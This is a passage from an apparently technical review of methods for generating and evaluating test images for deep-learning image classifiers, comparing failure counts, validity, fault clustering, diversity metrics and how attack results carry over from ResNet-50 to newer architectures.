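Yuan and colleagues evaluated the images with two standard scores that compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. They did not ask people to rate the images systematically. DeepWalk beat four mutation tools on both scores. On one, a distance for which lower is better, DeepWalk scored 54 and the others between 67 and 120. These scores suggest that its images look more natural overall, but they don't measure whether each image keeps its seed's label, so a set of realistic 9s could score well even if every seed was a 7.

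Their simplest check, for pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255, may be the most useful. They found that between 41% and 77% of the ImageNet images from the four mutation tools contained such values, which no ordinary image file can store. In one experiment, removing these images cut DeepHunter's failures from 18,371 to 7,446. Testers can avoid out-of-range values by clipping every pixel to the permitted range before running the classifier.

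### Are invalid images worth testing?

Dola and colleagues argue that invalid images add work and little value, because a developer has to look through them to find the real errors and may give up on the tool if there are too many. Invalid images can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. On one digit classifier, valid DeepXplore images covered 69% of the neurons, and adding invalid ones raised this to 81%. Ghobari and colleagues add that images the system will never receive take time away from finding flaws that matter.

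The opposing view is that a deployed classifier cannot control its inputs. A camera can fail or a user can upload the wrong file, and a confident label in response may cause harm. This kind of concern motivated SelfOracle. In simulated drives with conditions absent from training, such as darkness, rain and snow, it predicted 77% of the crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead.

However, most of those driving scenes were valid in Riccio and Tonella's sense. A person can usually see where the road goes in the rain, so driving off it is a real error. The example is a good reason to test images unlike the training data but a weaker reason to test meaningless ones, and much of the disagreement comes from calling both kinds "invalid".

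Testing with meaningless images is justified only if the system has some way to refuse them. Otherwise, misclassifying them shows only that the classifier can't abstain, which the developer already knew. Dola and colleagues sketch a "defensive" design in which a filter screens each image before it reaches the classifier. They would test the classifier only on images that resemble its training data, and the filter on a much wider range. A meaningless image is then a useful test of the filter, which should reject it.

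This plan's weakness is that it restricts the inputs the classifier has to handle. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 readable digits from DeepXplore. About nine in ten readable digits had kept their label, so most of the rejected images were true failures that the tester would never have seen. In use, the same filter would make the system refuse many digits that people can read. To detect this problem, the tester also has to run readable but unusual digits through the filter, with the digit itself as the expected answer.

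## Weighing failure counts against realism and diversity

A generator that reports 900 failures may be no more useful than one that reports 300 from the same seeds. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) note in *CAFD* that researchers commonly judge tests by how many misclassified images they contain. This measure relies on three doubtful assumptions: that every reported failure is real, that each one reveals something the others don't, and that the failures resemble those that will occur in use.

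### What a high count assumes

People confirmed only about six of SINVAD's 100 reported failures on house numbers, so a count of reported failures can be far too high. A tester can correct the count by having people check a random sample of the failures. For example, if one method reports 900 failures and another reports 300, but only 10% of the first method's failures and 60% of the second's are true, the corrected totals are 90 and 180, and the second method ranks higher.

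True failures can still repeat one another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that tests which keep exposing the same problem waste computing time and labelling work. Repeats have some value for retraining, which usually takes many examples of a weakness. But the developer has to discover each weakness first, and more misread 7s don't help find the others.

The failures are also not a random sample of the errors that will happen in use. For example, a fuzzer that can add fog may find 500 failures in fog for a camera that is only used indoors. Rare failures are still worth looking for, because a rare failure matters if it is dangerous or if an attacker can cause it deliberately, but the count alone doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

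### Six ways to count failures

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds broken | Seeds with at least one failing image, as a share of all seeds | More attempts per seed raise it |
| Images failing | Failing images, as a share of all generated images | A few fragile seeds can supply most of them |
| Wrong labels per seed | Different wrong classes reached from each seed | It can rise as images drift away from the seed's class |
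| Confusion pairs | Different pairs of true class and predicted class | Several faults can share one pair |
| Filled feature cells | Cells of a map like DeepHyperion's that contain a failure | It misses features that are not on the axes |
| Fault clusters | Groups of failing images with similar features | It depends on the clustering method |

The share of seeds broken depends heavily on the number of attempts per seed. If each altered image has an independent 5% chance of failing, 12 attempts per seed break about 46% of the seeds and 50 attempts break about 92%. Vekariya and colleagues therefore use this share to check whether a fuzzer spreads its attempts over all the seeds, rather than as a goal.

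Suppose generators A and B start from the same ten seeds, four of which are 7s, and make ten images from each. A produces 40 failures, all from the four 7s, and the classifier labels every one as 1. B produces 16 failures, two from each of eight seeds. For five of these seeds, the two images receive different wrong labels, and no two seeds share a confusion pair (the true label and the wrong one).

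| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Images failing | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Seeds broken | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong labels per seed | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Confusion pairs | 1 | 13 |

Although A produces more failing images, B does better on every other measure. B is better for finding out where the classifier is weak, but a developer who already knows that it confuses 7 with 1 might prefer A's 40 examples.

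The order of the tests also matters when people can look at only some of them. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) scores a ranked list by how quickly it reaches new confusion pairs, compared with the fastest possible order. A list that begins with 40 versions of the same image of a 7 would score badly.

### Grouping failures into faults

A classifier has no faulty line of code to point to. Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, explains that its failures often come from complex interactions between the input and the features it has learned, which makes a fault hard to define. Her team's solution is to group similar failures and treat each group as one fault:

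1. Run the classifier on its training and test images and collect every image it gets wrong.
2. Use VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, to turn each of these images into 512 features, and add the true label and the predicted label.
3. Compress the 514 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Find dense groups with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, and discard isolated images as noise.
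5. Repeat with different settings and choose the clearest grouping, using two numerical scores and a visual check of the features in each group.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied this to ordinary images, not generated ones:

| Classifier and dataset | Misclassified images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 9,270 | 85 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 11,296 | 137 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 6,793 | 141 |
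| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 187 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 177 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 3,160 | 147 |

LeNet-5 made more than three times as many errors on handwritten digits as the 12-layer network made on CIFAR-10, but its errors formed fewer than half as many clusters. The digit classifiers were unusually weak, and LeNet-5 was only 87.85% accurate on a dataset where 99% is normal, so a well-trained version might produce quite different clusters.

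To check whether a cluster represents one fault, they took each of the ten largest clusters for two of the classifiers and retrained the classifier on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images. Accuracy on the remaining 15% rose from zero to 67% for the 12-layer network and 69% for ResNet20, while accuracy on the other clusters rose to 28% and 30%.

The gap of about 39 points in each case is good evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that each has a single cause. The method groups images partly by their true and predicted labels, so extra training on cats mistaken for dogs might reduce that confusion whatever its cause. Comparing each cluster with a random group of failures that have the same true and predicted labels would help settle this.

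The number of clusters also depends on the method. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) applied the approach to Android apps and film reviews, among other data. Replacing UMAP with a simpler compression method cut the average clustering score from 0.87 to −0.21 for the apps and from 0.92 to 0.13 for the reviews, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A simpler approach merges only near-duplicates. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026), which tests systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, merges failures if they share a seed and a wrong output and activate the network in a similar way. Raising the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 increased DeepHunter's count from 5,400 to 5,540 and TensorFuzz's from 5,910 to 6,590, but didn't change the ranking of the tools. This method never merges failures from different seeds, so a fault that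 affects 500 seeds still counts at least 500 times.

Clusters can also help choose which images people should label. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the method of Aghababaeyan's team to find 319 clusters for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Their program, CAFD, then picked 100 of the 10,000 test images, and these revealed 75 clusters. Picking the 100 images with the smallest gap between the top two class scores revealed 55. This suggests that images close to a decision boundary often repeat the same problems.

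### Four generators on three datasets

Mzoughi and colleagues compared DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD. They tested LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 on ImageNet. Each generator started from 1,000 correctly classified test images per dataset, in ten groups of 100, and ran with its default settings. DeepHunter's results are averaged over six coverage criteria, and DeepFault's over three formulas for finding suspicious neurons.

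Besides the shares of broken seeds and failing images, they measured three properties. Perceptual distance compares the seed with the generated image, here using the features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and is 0 if the two are identical. Change size measures how much the pixels changed, and its spread is the standard deviation of change size across images. They used perceptual distance to judge naturalness and the spread to judge diversity.

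| Dataset and tool | Seeds broken | Images failing | Perceptual distance | Change size (spread) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.24% | 0.45 | 2.50 (0.64) | 2.15 |
| Digits, DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 (0.017) | 0.178 |
| Digits, AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 (0.52) | 15.6 |
| Digits, SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 (1.45) | 57.6 |
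| CIFAR-10, DeepHunter | 72.04% | 5.97% | 0.23 | 4.47 (1.81) | 46.34 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 (0.51) | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10, AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 (0.72) | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 (4.93) | 87 |
| ImageNet, DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.27% | 0.22 | 12.26 (4.56) | 1,080 |
| ImageNet, DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 (0.3) | 743.35 |
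| ImageNet, AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 (0.1) | 60 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite (0) | 540 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter broke 72.04% of the seeds, although only 5.97% of its images failed. Every broken seed needs at least one failing image, so DeepHunter must have made at least 12 images per seed on average (72.04 / 5.97). SINVAD broke fewer seeds, but 80.2% of its images failed, so the ranking of the two tools depends on which measure is used, as it does for generators A and B.

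SINVAD's share of failing images is higher than its share of broken seeds, which would be impossible if it had made the same number of images from every seed. It probably made more images from the seeds it broke, which would inflate the share of failing images.

DeepFault caused failures on 1% of the digit seeds and 90% of the CIFAR-10 seeds. Its settings probably left the digits almost untouched, since it changed them about 60 times less than the CIFAR-10 images (0.13 compared with 7.85). Mzoughi and colleagues suggest instead that its strategy doesn't suit simple images, but this is less convincing because DeepFault fooled digit classifiers most of the time in its developers' own experiments. They also find that DeepFault "performs consistently", which is hard to reconcile with results of 1%, 90% and 42.6%.

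SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless, because its autoencoder could not handle the photographs and produced invalid images, such as black ones. The infinite change size also suggests that the calculation failed, since two stored images cannot be infinitely far apart. If the seeds were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a program that returned a black square for every seed would score 99.9%, because the classifier would give every square the same label, which would be wrong for all but one class.

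SINVAD's autoencoder, rather than its search, kept it from running on ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella got it to run by replacing the autoencoder with BigGAN, though people still confirmed only about five of its 20 failures.

### What the running times include

AdvGAN seems the most practical tool for large images because it takes one minute per ImageNet photograph, compared with about 12 minutes for DeepFault and 18 for DeepHunter. But these times come from runs on only ten seeds, and AdvGAN took 15.6 seconds per digit, whereas its developers reported generating 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds once they had trained the network.

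AdvGAN's longer time, 156 seconds for ten digits, probably includes training. Mzoughi and colleagues explain SINVAD's slow runs on small images this way, but not AdvGAN's. If training took nearly all of the 156 seconds, a run of 1,000 digits would average about 0.16 seconds per digit. Their speed ranking may therefore apply only to very small runs.

Time per broken seed is a more useful measure than time per image. DeepFault processed digits 12 times as fast as DeepHunter but broke so few that each broken seed took about 18 seconds, compared with three for DeepHunter. On ImageNet, a broken seed took about three minutes with AdvGAN, 29 with DeepFault and 53 with DeepHunter.

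### Distance is not naturalness, and spread is not diversity

Perceptual distance measures how much an image has changed, not whether the result looks natural. A photograph of a different dog is natural but far from the seed, and adding a faint pattern of computed noise to the seed produces an unnatural image that is close to it. On digits, DeepHunter scores worst even though it uses ordinary changes such as rotation and blur, while AdvGAN scores best even though it adds a pattern learned to fool the classifier. Mzoughi and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of naturalness might contradict their results.

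A better approach is to compare the generated images with many real ones, rather than comparing each image only with its seed. In a study of XMutant, Chen and colleagues measured how closely the generated images cluster around real ones (density) and what share of the real images have a generated one nearby (coverage, which is unrelated to neuron coverage). High density with low coverage would mean that the images look realistic but resemble only a few of the real ones. Neither score measures whether the generated images are labeled correctly.

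The spread in change size has a similar problem. Brightening three photographs by 2, 6 and 10 units gives a spread of about 3.3, even though all three changes are of the same kind. Adding fog to one photograph, a hat to another and a tree to the third gives a spread of zero if each edit has a size of 6.

Geometric diversity comes closer to measuring variety in content. Aghababaeyan and colleagues put the VGG-16 features of each image into one row of a table V and calculate

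diversity = determinant of (V × V transposed)

The score is the square of the volume that the images' feature vectors span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two similar ones with (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.01. In tests on sets of 100 images, the score rose steadily as the images were drawn from more classes.

They also tested whether more diverse sets reveal more faults, using random sets of 100 to 1,000 ordinary images. For four of the classifiers, the correlation between diversity and the number of fault clusters was between 0.25 and 0.39. These correlations are modest, but neuron coverage rarely showed any significant correlation. Both the diversity score and the clusters use VGG-16 features, which could have created an artificial correlation. A check on two classifiers found no sign of this, since sets that covered more clusters of images in general did not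 contain more fault clusters.

Geometric diversity has practical limits too. A single duplicate image reduces the score to zero, and a set can't contain more images than there are features. The formula also doesn't exclude meaningless images, so a tester should apply it only to failures that people have confirmed.

### Do more failures mean less natural images?

Mzoughi and colleagues report that failures increase as naturalness decreases, because stronger changes are more likely to cause an error. Their results only partly support this, even if we accept perceptual distance as a measure of naturalness.

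On digits, the relation is mostly reversed. Among AdvGAN, SINVAD and DeepHunter, the more seeds a tool broke, the closer its images were to the seeds. Only DeepFault fits the claim, with few failures and little change to the images. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault fits again, with the most failures and the largest distance from the seeds, but SINVAD broke the fewest seeds and had the second-largest distance.

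The ImageNet results offer the best support. With SINVAD's invalid images excluded, the three remaining tools rank in the same order by failing images and by distance. However, DeepHunter broke slightly more seeds than AdvGAN, even though its distance was smaller.

Individual tools don't follow one pattern across datasets either. DeepFault caused more failures on datasets where its distance was larger, while AdvGAN caused fewer. Comparisons across datasets are less reliable, because the same distance may mean something different for a digit than for a photograph.

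In principle, there is a trade-off between failure count and realism within a single method. Allowing larger changes adds candidates without removing any, so a complete search finds at least as many failures. This doesn't apply to comparisons between methods, because a better search can find more failures with the same amount of change. For example, XMutant found more failures than DeepJanus, and people judged that its digits kept their labels more often.

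Completely natural images can also have a high failure rate. Sivakumar and colleagues measured 27% accuracy on the hand-picked photographs of ImageNet-A. A generator that could find images like these could produce many failures without giving up realism, although the accuracy figure doesn't measure how common such images are.

### Do the results apply to newer classifiers?

Much of the evidence on test generators comes from LeNet, VGG and ResNet classifiers. Mzoughi and colleagues included the newer EfficientNetB3, but only with ImageNet, so their results can't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the dataset. They also had to rewrite parts of the tools for this setup, which may partly explain DeepHunter's lower success there.

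Song, Go and Jung (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. They ran four older attacks on ImageNet classifiers with at most 100 queries per image. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, Swin and DeiT are transformers, and MambaVision uses another recent design.

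| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT | MambaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.56% | 5.83% | 4.08% | 5.93% | 3.42% |
| DIFAttack | 46.67% | 17.18% | 23.93% | 25.42% | 17.22% |
| CGAttack | 43.99% | 22.19% | 19.54% | 16.31% | 13.38% |
| MCGAttack | 82.62% | 49.39% | 23.82% | 26.59% | 20.85% |

Every attack did much worse on the newer classifiers, and the ranking changed too. MCGAttack led DIFAttack by 36 points on ResNet-50 but fell slightly behind it on Swin. Three of the attacks use information learned from other classifiers, and that information may have suited ResNet-50 better. AdvFlow doesn't use any, but its success rate fell just as sharply. These are attacks, not test generators, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a generator's failure count or rank on ResNet-50 will hold for a newer classifier.

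Visible, natural-looking changes seem to carry over better from one classifier to another. Song and colleagues' own method uses an image editor to change the background, the weather, or an object's material or colour. It had the highest success rate on all eight classifiers they tested, and images made to fool one classifier often fooled others. They used a language model to check that the main object was still there, so the number of true failures is less certain.

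The tests by Sivakumar and colleagues support the same conclusion, because the images they selected with ResNet-50 were also hard for newer classifiers such as ConvNeXt. Versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel attacks or changes in image style did no better than the standard version.

Newer designs are not always harder to fool. *SPOOF* (2025) repeated the early experiments with unrecognisable images on modern classifiers. The transformer ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool, giving wrong answers with near-certainty after far fewer queries than the convolutional networks needed.

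Generating new tests for every classifier takes time, so *GIST* (2023) proposes reusing test sets made for other models if they have the property the tester wants, such as revealing the same types of fault. Tests that made one classifier fail are a quick first check on another, but passing them is weak evidence of reliability because they target the first model's weaknesses. The glasses detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, relied on different irrelevant features, so tests that exposed one detector's dependence on eyebrows could miss the other's dependence on lighting.
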